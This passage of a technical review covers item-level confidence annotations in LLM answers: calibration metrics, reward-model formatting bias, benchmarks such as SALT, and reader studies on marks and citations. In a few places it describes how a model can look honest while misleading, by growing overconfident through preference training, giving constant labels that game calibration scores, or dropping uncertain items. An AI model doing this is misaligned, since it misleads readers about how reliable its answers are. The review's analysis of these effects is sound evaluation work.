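Models may also be biased when they rate their own work. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (June 2026), Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense gave six open models multiple-choice questions with proposed answers, presenting each answer once as the model's own and once as the user's. On average, models were 27 percentage points more confident in answers presented as their own when they chose from phrases such as "very high", 18 points when they gave a percentage, and 16 points when the researchers measured the probability they assigned to "true".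 The differences ranged from almost nothing for Llama 3.1 70B to 46 points for Qwen3 30B.

When scoring is a separate step, the remedy is to paste the answer into the user's message before asking for a confidence score. This doesn't help a model that scores each sentence as it writes. Training on outside labels might remove the bias, but neither LoVeC nor CURE measured it.

Scores may also stop working on new kinds of question. In *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025) used 19 scoring methods to choose thresholds meant to catch a given share of errors. When they asked Llama 3 8B whether its trivia answers were true, a threshold set on other trivia questions missed its target by 3.5 percentage points on average, while one set on mathematics problems missed by 25.5. Scores calibrated on biographies may therefore not work on product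 tables.

### How preference training favours lists

Most assistants are also trained on human preferences. A *reward model* learns to predict which of two answers people would choose, and the assistant learns to produce answers that score well. In 2024, another Zhang and colleagues showed that human annotators and strong preference models often favour lists, bold type and emojis. Researchers have since measured how a small preference grows and tried to correct it.

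*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) describes an experiment that added a few misleading pairs to clean training data. The version formatted as a list was wrongly labeled better in 1.4% of the pairs, and a version in bold type was wrongly labeled better in 0.7%. The resulting reward model preferred lists 92.5% of the time and bold type 89.0%.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) found in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* that when only one of two answers in real training data was structured, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. When the researchers changed little except the format, preference models chose the structured version 89.5% of the time. The models disagreed with the majority of people shown the same pairs in only about 15% of cases. Lists are thus popular partly for good reason, but a reader can like a list without thinking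 that all its items are equally well supported.

The same models disagreed with people more than half the time about vague answers, which the models chose much more often than people did. Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained the reward models on pairs in which the exaggerated version was labeled worse. Across all five features they studied, disagreement with people fell only from 39.4% to 32.5%.

Newer methods change the reward model without retraining it. *SteerRM* (2026) reports that different reward models represent formatting in similar ways in their early layers, so one set of corrections can be reused. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the final step that turns a reward model's internal representation into a score. It identifies which features, such as length or a confident tone, influence the scores on a new set of answers, then reduces their weight. On pairs where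 style conflicted with people's preferences, five reward models agreed with people 33% of the time before the correction and 51% after it, a large improvement but still only about chance level.

A reward model biased towards confident answers could train a model to stop marking poorly supported items. It would score a guess such as "Product D: 17 minutes" above "Product D: no test found", because the guess sounds more helpful. Developers who teach a model to mark its weak items should therefore check that it still does so after later preference training.

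### Removing, generalising or rewording a weak item

A system can replace a low-confidence claim with a more general one instead of printing a low score. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) describes a method called *selective abstraction*, which splits an answer into atomic claims and has the model rate its confidence in each. For every claim below a chosen threshold, the model writes increasingly general versions, such as "born on July 24, 1897", "born in July 1897" and "born in 1897". The system keeps the most specific version that reaches the threshold, or deletes the claim if none does. The model then rewrites the answer.

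Generalising is useful only if enough information remains, so Goren and colleagues measured it by how far a claim narrows the possibilities:

$$I(c) = 1 - \frac{\log(\text{number of people who fit the claim})}{\log(\text{number of people})}.$$

Wikidata, a public database, lists about 12.4 million people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore scores 0.39 and "born in England" 0.28. Replacing the first with the second keeps about 70% of the information that deleting the claim would lose.

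Selective abstraction was tested with five models on 183 biographies and 76 other questions that called for long answers. Compared with deleting doubtful claims, it reduced the average error rate across different amounts of retained information by 21% on biographies and 13% on the other questions. The largest reduction was 36%, for GPT-5.2. Simply asking the model to revise each doubtful claim worked almost as well, and selective abstraction's advantage over that method was only 7% to 8%.

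Widening the guess about E in the purifier list to "between 10 and 40 minutes" would make E hard to rank and its time hard to compare with the others. The user also couldn't tell from the range whether E's performance varies or nobody has tested it. Goren and colleagues themselves warn readers not to treat a generalised claim as verified.

Another option keeps the claim and adds a hedge. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that corrects a confidence score, looks up phrases that express roughly that level of confidence, and has a model work them into the answer. The assistant needs no retraining. However, language models rated how much confidence each phrase expresses, so human readers may interpret "probably" differently.

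### Training data for structured answers

The trained methods have the least evidence on structured answers.

| Method | What the tests covered |
|---|---|
| Formula combining frequency and a verifier | Trivia and common misconceptions |
| LoVeC | Paragraphs about people and other subjects, and short trivia answers |
| CURE | Biographies and other long answers |
| Selective abstraction | Biographies and other long answers |
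| Agreement across file formats (Voss) | Questions about existing tables |
| CONSTRUCT | Data fields extracted from documents |
| *Beyond Logprobs* | Data fields extracted from business documents |
| EviRank | Ranked recommendations |

CURE comes closest to a trained method for lists, because it lists scored claims before writing its answer. But its tests didn't include rankings, where an item's position is also a claim, or tables, where the model has to fill a fixed set of cells.

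Training data for lists and tables would have to present the same facts in a paragraph, a bullet list and a table, with the same labels in each. Otherwise the model could learn to give table cells high confidence because most tables in its training data were accurate. Each item would need separate labels for its value and its source. For a ranking, the data would also have to record which pairs of items the evidence can put in order and which important items are missing.

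Some cells in the training tables should have no answer. As in Shan and colleagues' training for abstention, pairs of examples could ask the same question with different evidence, such as purifier D's noise level with and without the document that gives it. CURE's rewards would suit these cells, since they give 0.4 for a correct value, −0.6 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. A model would then get the highest expected reward by filling a cell when the value is more than 60% likely to be correct and abstaining when it is less likely.

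The preference data should also include pairs in which a plain answer with accurate notes on each item's support is preferred to a tidy list without notes. To keep the model from learning to favor notes even when they are wrong, other pairs should have the same notes in both answers but attach them to the wrong items in one. For example, the worse answer could swap the notes on a guess and on an item tested in four laboratories.

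## Scoring the accuracy of item-level annotations

To test whether a model's confidence scores are useful, researchers collect many scored items, find out which are correct, and compare the scores with those results. They mostly use three measurements, and a model can get a perfect result on one of them by giving every item the same score.

### Three measurements and a constant label

Suppose there are $N$ items. The model gives item $i$ a confidence $p_i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the item is correct and 0 if it isn't.

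*Expected calibration error* (ECE) sorts the items into bins by confidence, for example 0–10%, 10–20% and so on. It takes the gap between average confidence and the share of correct items in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

The *Brier score* is the average squared error, so lower is better:

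$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2.$$

*AUROC*, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct item has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Ties count as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(p^+ > p^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(p^+ = p^-).$$

CURE had an AUROC of about 0.67, meaning it scored correct claims above incorrect ones about two times in three. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

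Suppose that out of 1,000 items, half are 90% likely to be correct and half are 50% likely, so about 700 are correct. If a model labels all of them 70%, its confidence matches its accuracy, so its ECE is zero. Its Brier score is $0.7 \times 0.3^2 + 0.3 \times 0.7^2 = 0.21$. Every comparison between a correct and an incorrect item is a tie, so its AUROC is 0.50.

If the model labels the strong items 90% and the weak ones 50%, the ECE is still zero, but the Brier score falls to

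$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(0.9 \times 0.1^2 + 0.1 \times 0.9^2) + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.5^2 = 0.17.$$

There are $700 \times 300 = 210{,}000$ pairs of a correct and an incorrect item. The correct item has the higher label in 112,500 of them and the same label in 85,000, which gives an AUROC of about 0.74.

| Label on strong items | Label on weak items | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
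| 90% | 50% | 0 | 0.17 | 0.74 |
| 100% | 40% | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| 50% | 90% | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.26 |

The first row puts a number on the uniform confidence that a plain list implies. Its ECE is the same as the second row's and better than the third's, even though the third row's labels, while exaggerated, would help a reader decide what to check. A model can therefore be well calibrated and still give a guess and a well-tested fact the same confidence. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) calls this a degenerate case and reports AUROC beside ECE for that reason.

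The result also depends on the bins. With a single bin, all four rows have an ECE of zero, including the last, where the labels are reversed. A small sample distorts the comparison further. If a perfectly calibrated model spreads 100 items evenly over ten bins, chance alone can produce an ECE of about 0.1, while a constant label puts every item in one bin and gets about 0.04.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, found no calibration results in the public reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They want every benchmark to report calibration. In their example, two models are both right 90% of the time, but only one flags its errors. They attribute the difference to calibration, but it is discrimination, since a model that labeled every answer 90% would be perfectly calibrated and flag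 nothing. They consider AUROC less useful in deployment because it ignores the size of the confidence scores. That criticism is fair when a program acts on every item above 95%, but someone deciding which two bullets to check mostly needs the order of the scores.

Nearly constant labels are common. In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) examined 685,000 answers to science and mathematics questions from up to 20 models. When asked to state their confidence, the models repeatedly gave the same few high values. Müller and colleagues warn that ECE can look deceptively low if such values are close to a model's average accuracy, so they show a plot of confidence against accuracy beside each ECE.

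AUROC can also mislead, because no single value counts as good. In the example, labels that put every item in the correct half would score at most 0.74. Chance decides the rest, so a developer who required 0.9 would reject even perfect labels.

Notes such as "one laboratory test" contain no probability, so ECE and the Brier score don't apply to them. A tester can instead check whether each note is true, then calculate the share of correct items under each kind of note. If "seller's figure" items are correct as often as "four laboratory tests" items, the notes may be accurate, but they don't help readers find errors.

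The tester also has to decide what counts as correct. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty in Language Models*, scored GPT-3.5's trivia answers by their similarity to a reference answer. One confidence measure looked worse than the others when loose matches counted as correct, but best when only close matches did. They propose checking whether average answer quality rises with confidence, which requires no cut-off. For the purifiers, that would mean checking whether the error in minutes shrinks as the stated confidence grows.

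### Scoring within each list

Pooling items from many lists can hide the same failure. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* with ten answers to each of two questions, and the arithmetic is the same for two lists of ten items. In the first list, nine items are correct and the model labels all ten 100%. In the second, one item is correct and the model labels all ten 0%. The pooled AUROC is 0.90, although the AUROC within each list is 0.50 because all its labels are identical. A reader can tell from the labels that the second list is unreliable, but not which of its items are wrong.

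Suppose another model puts the items of each list in perfect order, labelling the strongest 100%, the next 90%, and so on down to 10%. Its AUROC is 1 within each list but only 0.68 when the lists are pooled, because many wrong items in the hard list get higher labels than correct items in the easy one. Someone choosing by pooled AUROC would pick the model whose labels don't help separate correct items from wrong ones within a list. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) warns that pooling can reverse the ranking of two methods in this way.

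Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gives a formula for the mixture:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}},$$

where $\lambda$ is the share of correct–incorrect pairs that come from the same list. In the example with two lists, $\lambda$ is 0.18. With 100 such lists, half of them easy and half hard, it is about 0.004, so a model that went from useless to perfect within every list would raise the pooled figure by only about 0.2 percentage points.

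This has misled researchers who try to predict whether a model will solve a mathematics problem. Bulut closely reconstructed a published method that reads the model's internal state after four tokens (words or pieces of words). The reconstruction had a pooled AUROC of 0.849, but 0.496 among attempts at the same problem. A score based only on the problem's difficulty reached 0.873 on 192,000 answers from DeepSeek-R1.

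Zhou and colleagues tested five models with four measures of certainty. In all twenty combinations, the measure separated easy questions from hard ones better than it separated right answers from wrong ones. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a small model to state its chance of completing multi-step tasks in text-based worlds. After training, the model's estimates showed from the first step which tasks it would fail, but they were worse at separating successful attempts from failed ones at the same task.

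Stated confidence can still help separate correct from incorrect attempts when difficulty is equal. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.74 for this comparison, averaged over nine benchmarks and four models. A tester therefore has to measure each model instead of assuming that its stated confidence is uninformative.

Within-list AUROC is defined only for lists that contain both correct and incorrect items, so a model could give low scores to items in an entirely correct list without affecting it. The Brier score penalizes those false alarms. Pooled AUROC is still worth reporting because it helps readers who have several lists and want to know which one to doubt.

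### SALT: exact answers in place of judges

Those studies compared whole attempts rather than the items within one answer. Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) tested individual items with their benchmark, SALT, in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, which appeared at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference.

Most tests of long answers rely on people or other models to judge each claim, and their mistakes distort the results. If correct and incorrect items are equally common and a random share $r$ of the judgements is wrong, an AUROC of $A$ falls by about

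$$r\,(2A - 1).$$

If 10% of the judge's decisions are wrong, a perfect model appears to score 0.90, and a model with a true score of 0.74 appears to score 0.69. The judge's errors therefore lower the measured score more when the labels are better.

SALT avoids judges by using tasks whose full answer a program can calculate beforehand. In the six main tasks, models multiply matrices in two ways, predict the output of code, convert DNA sequences, work out which logical variables are true, and list every word of a given kind, such as colours, in the order they appear in a passage. Each answer has many small parts, which a program marks by exact comparison. The 1,748 problems have almost 55,000 parts in total, and Amit and colleagues can generate new problems that no model has seen in training.

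Researchers tested more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, and scored their confidence in both small and large units of an answer. In a matrix, the small unit is one number and the large unit is a row. Confidence scores were clearly better at distinguishing correct rows from incorrect ones than at doing the same for individual numbers. When the researchers compared small units within a single answer, many models had an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.7. A model's confidence might therefore justify a warning beside a table row without showing which cell is wrong.

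Amit and colleagues don't claim to have fully explained the gap, which was small for DNA but large for collecting words. The confidence scores of correct and incorrect small units overlapped heavily in the two tasks they plotted. One likely cause is that SALT compares units by position, so a model that misses one colour gets every later colour marked wrong, even though nothing about those words would make the model less confident in them. Another possibility is that a row combines many weak signals. Errors tend to cluster in these answers, and when 15% of the earlier units were wrong, the next one was correct only about half the time. Several slightly doubtful numbers may therefore reveal a bad row even if none of them stands out.

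SALT also has a real example of calibration improving while discrimination worsened. In matched pairs of models, those trained to reason step by step typically had about 16% lower ECE than ordinary ones, but about 5% lower AUROC. Prompting the reasoning models to think step by step as well increased these reductions to 21% and 12%. A developer who looked only at ECE would have missed the worse discrimination. Using a statistical analysis, Amit and colleagues attributed the better calibration to the reasoning models' higher accuracy, not to better detection of their own errors.

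Correcting scores afterwards can have the same effect. The method that reduced ECE most replaces each score with the average accuracy of its bin. This creates ties between items that had different scores, and it made the ranking worse.

Most of the confidence scores came from the probabilities of the words in the answer. Scores the models stated themselves did worse on both calibration and ranking. SALT shows that item-level confidence can fail even with flawless marking, but not how often it will fail in a product table. A matrix entry is very different from a fact about an air purifier, and the best scoring methods on SALT were often not the best on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

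### A hundred claims about twenty people

*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, September 2026) audited the kind of text people ask for. DeepSeek Flash wrote five claims about each of 20 people and gave a confidence for each claim. Claude Sonnet 5 compared the claims with the subjects' Wikipedia articles and could not see the confidences.

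| Verdict | Claims | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 83 | 0.919 |
| Contradicted | 5 | 0.830 |
| Insufficient evidence | 12 | Not included in the scoring |

A model with no special training had an AUROC of 0.884 on the 88 claims with a clear verdict. But only five of those claims were false, and one of the five had a confidence of at least 0.90. A sixth false claim with a higher confidence than all the true ones would have reduced the AUROC to about 0.74.

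The figure is also pooled across biographies. Each biography had only five claims, so at most 20 of the 415 pairs compare a true and a false claim about the same person. The audit shows that DeepSeek Flash was usually less confident in these few errors, but it gives almost no evidence about whether a reader of one biography could find the false line.

Most readers would see both average confidence scores, 0.919 and 0.830, as high, so the scores can order claims well without making readers more cautious about the lower-scored ones.

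Meyer and colleagues checked all 20 claims that Sonnet had called contradicted and changed 15 of the verdicts. They didn't check the "supported" verdicts in the same way, so some of those may still be wrong. They also tested confidence scores on trivia questions. Rewording the request for a score, while keeping the answer the same, moved between 4% and 9% of answers across a threshold of 0.8.

### Order, omitted items and abstentions

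Scores for individual facts don't measure whether a ranking is in the right order, so a ranking has to be tested by pairs. The tester counts how many pairs the list orders correctly, out of all the pairs that the reference data can clearly separate. If the answer uses tiers, the tester scores only pairs from different tiers and reports how many pairs share a tier. Without that second number, a model could put all the items in one tier and appear to have made no errors.

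An item's membership in a ranked list and its position should be scored separately. Suppose the correct ranking is A, B, C, D, E and the assistant answers B, C, D, E. Scoring by position, as SALT does, counts all four items as wrong. Aligning the matching items first counts all four as right and one as missing. Amit and colleagues prefer scoring by position because a correct number in the wrong place in a matrix is an error. In a product ranking, however, the assistant would be right that B belongs on the list and wrong that B is first, and a reader may care about only one of those claims.

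Confidence scores cover only the items an answer includes, so omissions need a separate measure. *Recall* is the share of the items belonging in an answer that it includes. Measuring it requires a reference list, such as the one in *UncLE* (2025), a benchmark that specifies which aspects of a person, company, film, astronomical object or disease an answer should cover. Without this check, a model can improve its Brier score by leaving out items it is unsure about. Having every model annotate the same finished list also helps, because no model can then choose easier items.

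For abstentions, the two rates from EviBench are the right starting point: how often the model abstains when the evidence is missing, and how often it does so when the evidence is there. Combining them into one score requires a price for errors. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing never costs anything. If a correct answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer $-c$, a model gains by answering only when its chance of being correct is above

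$$\frac{c}{1+c}.$$

CURE's rewards amount to a penalty of 1.5, which gives its 60% threshold, and a penalty of 3 would raise the threshold to 75%.

### A minimum evaluation protocol

1. Data. Use about 500 lists for each format and subject the assistant will handle, and keep them separate from any data used to train or adjust the scores. If a five-item list has one error, random labels give it an AUROC with a standard deviation of 0.35, so 200 such lists fix the average to within about 0.05. When 90% of items are correct, independently of one another, only 41% of five-item lists contain an error, which is why 200 useful lists require about 500 in total. Include fields that the evidence can't fill. Where possible, choose facts that a program can check, and otherwise have a person review every item marked wrong and a random sample of those marked right.

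2. Unit of scoring. Score atomic claims, and count a whole item as correct only if all its claims are. Zhang, Yang and colleagues, in *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations*, make the case against one score per response, which can't describe an answer that mixes accurate and inaccurate claims. Decide before the test what counts as correct, such as a time within two minutes of the true one.

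3. Baselines. Compare the model's scores with three cheap substitutes. The first is a constant label equal to the accuracy on separate data. The second gives every item the average confidence of its list, which keeps any knowledge of which lists are easy and removes everything else. The third uses only an item's position and length. In Hathidara's tests, a predictor that knew only how far a task had gone and how long the output was beat the trained confidence scores in two of three environments.

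4. Metrics. Report the Brier score, ECE with its plot, average within-list AUROC, pooled AUROC, the share of testable pairs in the right order, recall and both abstention rates. Calculate 95% intervals by resampling whole lists, because items in one list often share a source and go wrong together.

5. Pass conditions. Set these before seeing the results. The figures below are starting points, and a medical summary should have stricter ones than a list of board games.

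| Test | Condition |
|---|---|
| Brier score | Lower than all three baselines, with intervals for the differences that exclude zero |
| Within-list AUROC | Whole interval above 0.5 |
| ECE | At most 0.05 in each format |
| Order | More testable pairs in the right order than a random ranking would have, with an interval that excludes chance |
| Recall | No more than 2 percentage points below the same model without annotations |
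| Abstention | On at least 90% of fields without evidence and at most 10% of fields with it |
| Rewording | All of the above still hold when the request for confidence is phrased differently |

Labeling every item 70% passes on ECE but fails on the Brier score and within-list AUROC. GPT-5.5's abstention rates on EviBench, 97% and 16%, would meet the first half of the abstention condition but not the second.

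## Testing whether annotations help readers

An assistant's marks could pass every accuracy test and still not help readers, who may overlook them, misread them or overreact to them. Only trials with readers can show whether the marks help. Most trials so far have used short answers or passages of text instead of lists, so their results apply to lists only by analogy.

### Marks on single facts

An early experiment tested a simple mark, a coloured background behind a number. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) asked 120 people which SUV in each of three pairs had more cargo space for its length. Participants looked up the measurements with a search tool built on GPT-3. One group saw plain text. Another saw a number on a green background if the model had given it a probability above 50%, and on a red background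 otherwise. A third group saw only the red backgrounds.

The tool was largely reliable on the first two pairs, and all three groups did well. On the third pair, its first answer was often wrong, typically because it gave a large car a very small cargo space. The two groups that saw colours saw this doubtful number in red. On that pair, 26% of the people who saw plain text chose the right car, compared with 58% of those who saw both colours and 53% of those who saw only red.

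The marks helped because they prompted people to ask follow-up questions. Among participants whose first question asked for the whole comparison, 15 of the 31 who saw marks asked a useful follow-up question about the third pair, compared with 2 of the 19 who saw none. The marks did little harm when the tool was right. On the second pair, 5 of 24 people with marks asked a follow-up question they didn't need, compared with 2 of 19 without, and the marks did not reduce accuracy.

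The conditions favoured the marks, however. Spatharioti and colleagues picked a case in which the wrong number had a low probability. After the first question about the third pair, they gave the tool the true measurements for every later question, so anyone who asked again was likely to get the right answer. In ordinary use, a model may give a wrong number a high probability and then repeat it. Even with this help, more than four in ten people who saw the marks chose the wrong car.

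Later experiments had less encouraging results. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that marks on individual words or parts of words made people agree with the AI more often without making them better at detecting errors. Marks on the relations between facts led people to click fewer links and run fewer web searches, so they may have treated the marks as a substitute for checking. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) highlighted the facts that an answer took from the user's question. The highlights helped people under time pressure recognise correct answers, but also tended to convince people that wrong answers were correct.

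One possible explanation is that a red number in the car comparison gave people an obvious next step, while a mark in a longer text doesn't show what may be wrong or where to look. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool of the same name that lists the uncertain passages in order of priority, explains what might be wrong with each, and suggests how to check it. Eighteen participants prepared AI-written texts for a teammate and could check only five statements in each text. Everyone did the task once with U-Lens and once with plain labels that rated the support for each sentence as low, medium or high.

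| Average result | Sentence labels | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the whole task | 28.8 minutes | 22.3 minutes |
| Checks spent on statements without errors, out of 5 | 1.75 | 0.13 |
| Correct judgments about the checked statements | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| Quality of the note to the teammate, out of 5 | 2.75 | 3.59 |

The difference in correct judgments could be due to chance, but the other differences are statistically significant. U-Lens clearly led people to the errors. But nearly every statement they checked with it contained an error, so their 72.5% accuracy means they still misjudged about a quarter of those errors.

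All participants were between 18 and 26. None did the task without any marks, so the study can't show that either version is better than plain text. It also can't separate the effect of the priority list from that of the explanations. Thirteen participants said that U-Lens pointed out details they would normally have assumed were right, such as a birthplace. But six worried that it broke up their reading, and one admitted to not reading the unmarked text very carefully.

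An assistant could easily use the priority list by writing under the purifier list, "The first thing to check is Product C's time, which comes from the seller."

### Marks and warnings on whole answers

A single label for a whole answer takes less space, but it can't show which part to check. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, tested such labels on 5,151 American adults. Each participant saw one screenshot of a chatbot giving a right or wrong answer to a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some screenshots had no indicator. Others had a high or low confidence label, a more prominent bubble with the same label, a percentage (85% or 30%), icons for sources, or source icons with a phrase such as "Plant experts agree".

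High confidence raised an answer's perceived accuracy from 3.62 to 3.77 on a five-point scale. Whether the answer was actually correct made almost exactly the same difference. The researchers had attached high and low confidence to both right and wrong answers, and found no sign that the effect depended on whether the answer was right. The type of indicator also mattered little, and no type reliably changed perceived accuracy compared with showing no indicator.

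Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer affected their trust. This is only weak evidence against the indicators, since they are of little use once the reader knows whether the answer is right. Participants' inability to act on the indicators by searching or asking again is a bigger limitation. The confidence levels were also unrelated to correctness, so the experiment couldn't show whether accurate ones would help.

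Warren and colleagues interviewed eight other people and found conflicting ideas of what a percentage means. Some thought it was the probability that the answer was correct. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One participant thought high confidence meant the system had already "double-checked", so she wouldn't need to. Several people switched between meanings during the interview, although most preferred percentages to words.

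A percentage above a list would be even more ambiguous. "85% confident" over five items could mean that each item has an 85% chance of being right, or that there is an 85% chance that all five are right. In the first case, if the errors are independent, the chance that all five are right is only about 44%.

Wording can also sway people regardless of the evidence. In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) showed 68 people factual answers with the model's reasoning, and sometimes added a sentence in which the model sounded certain or hesitant. These sentences, too, were unrelated to whether the reasoning was sound. People accepted 96% of answers with the certain sentence, 91% with neither, and 84% with the hesitant one.

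General warnings can also lower trust less than specific ones do. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared the usual one-line disclaimer with a series of cards that described specific risks and gave examples from health conversations. Among 500 participants, those who read the cards trusted language models less for health information than those who saw the disclaimer (2.73 versus 3.13 on a five-point scale). Cards about health risks lowered trust more than cards about AI risks in general.

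The cards did not make people more confident about deciding when to rely on a model. Average confidence was 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 with the disclaimer, a difference that could be due to chance. The study measured how sure people felt, so their decisions may have improved without their noticing. Still, a warning that makes readers doubt all five purifiers equally doesn't help them choose which one to check.

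### Citations and supporting evidence

A citation shows the reader where to check, but few people follow it. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions each and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Each answer came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw citations to relevant web pages, while others saw random citations taken from earlier participants' questions.

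Participants trusted answers with citations more, and one citation raised trust about as much as five. The researchers report that even random citations raised trust, though less than relevant ones did. Participants checked the citations for only 193 of 1,976 answers, or just under 10%. "Checking" meant holding the mouse over a citation to see its web address, so even fewer people may have read a cited page. When people checked random citations, their average trust was 7.55, no higher than the 7.73 for answers without citations.

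People chose which citations to check, and they may have checked because they already doubted the answer. The experiment therefore can't establish that checking exposed the random citations. The researchers found even the relevant pages by searching Google for the chatbot's finished answer, so the results show that a citation can increase trust without having contributed anything to the answer.

An assistant can save readers effort by showing them the evidence. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested this with tables that an AI had filled in from three articles about endangered animals. The 162 participants each judged 15 table entries, such as a study's location or main finding. The researchers had put errors in 30% of the entries. One group could open the whole article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the entry, and a third saw an explanation written by a language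 model.

The groups judged 86%, 83% and 81% of the entries correctly, differences that could be due to chance. But they accepted very different shares of the entries as correct: 71.5% with the article, 64.7% with the paragraphs and 86.5% with the explanations. The two sets of figures together show roughly which mistakes people made. If $r$ is the share of right entries that readers accept and $w$ is the share of wrong ones, then

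$$\text{accepted} = 0.7r + 0.3w, \qquad \text{accuracy} = 0.7r + 0.3(1-w).$$

Solving these equations for each group gives the following approximate results.

| For every 100 entries, 30 of them wrong | Whole article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong entries accepted | 8 | 6 | 18 |
| Right entries rejected | 6 | 11 | 1 |
| Average time per correct judgment | 46 seconds | 33 seconds | 25 seconds |

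With the AI explanations, readers accepted more than half of the wrong entries. They rejected almost no correct ones, so their overall accuracy looked respectable. The difference appeared mainly in entries that required a list or summary, such as the threats to an animal. Readers also had more trust in the AI that had filled in the table when they saw explanations, although they did not trust the explanations more than the other kinds of evidence.

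This was a hard test for explanations, because the researchers had the model justify every entry, even the wrong ones. In some cases its explanation gave reasons against a wrong entry anyway. Explanations that give reasons both for and against each entry might do better. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites an earlier study with a similar pattern, in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources made them rely less on wrong ones.

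### The implied truth effect

Marking some items can change how readers judge the rest. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) found that warnings on some false headlines made people believe the unmarked ones more. In their first study, 5,271 people rated the accuracy of 24 political headlines, half of them false. Some participants saw no tags, while others saw six of the twelve false headlines tagged "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers", a label Facebook had introduced after the 2016 US election.

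On a scale from 0 to 1, the tag lowered the perceived accuracy of false headlines from 0.220 to 0.187. Perceived accuracy rose from 0.220 to 0.229 for false headlines without a tag, and from 0.530 to 0.542 for true ones. These effects are tiny, perhaps because many participants didn't notice the tag.

In the second study, 1,568 people said which headlines they would consider sharing. The mark was much more visible this time, with the word "FALSE" stamped in red across the picture. One group saw it on three-quarters of the false headlines. Another group also saw "TRUE" on three-quarters of the true ones, as a possible remedy.

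| Headlines people would consider sharing | No stamps | "FALSE" only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, stamped | None stamped | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, unstamped | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, stamped | None stamped | None stamped | 46.0% |
| True, unstamped | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |

With only "FALSE" stamps, people became more willing to share the false headlines that the fact-checkers had missed. Adding "TRUE" stamps slightly reversed this effect, but it also made people less willing to share unstamped true headlines.

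Participants were told that an unstamped headline might not have been checked, but 38% of those who saw only "FALSE" stamps said they thought the unstamped headlines had been checked and found true. Among participants who also saw stamps marking true headlines, the share was 16%.

Trusting unmarked headlines more isn't necessarily a mistake. Suppose a reader expects a share $p$ of the headlines to be true, and fact-checkers examine a share $c$ without making errors. If they mark only the false ones, the probability that an unmarked headline is true is

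$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)(1-c)}.$$

In the second study, half of the headlines were true and the fact-checkers had examined three-quarters of them, so the probability that an unstamped headline was true rose from 50% to 80%. Sixteen of the twenty unstamped headlines were true, so readers were right to trust the unstamped ones more on average, but the four false ones gained undeserved credibility. When the checkers also mark the true headlines, a missing mark is not evidence either way, and the probability returns to $p$.

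Warnings can therefore do more harm than good if they catch too few errors. If a mark lowers belief in a marked false item by $a$ and raises belief in an unmarked one by $b$, the two effects cancel out when the share of false items that carry a mark is

$$\frac{b}{a+b}.$$

Pennycook and colleagues estimate this point at about one-third. Their sharing results for false headlines give 32%, and their accuracy ratings give 21%. Neither figure is a safe target for an AI assistant, because both depend on how visible the mark is and how much checking readers think has happened.

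### Lists with only some items marked

None of these experiments tested a partly annotated list, but the same reasoning applies. Suppose a reader expects 80% of a list's items to be right, and the assistant has checked half the list and marked every error it found. The chance that an unmarked item is right rises to about 89%, but a reader who wrongly assumes that the assistant checked everything will treat the unmarked items as certain.

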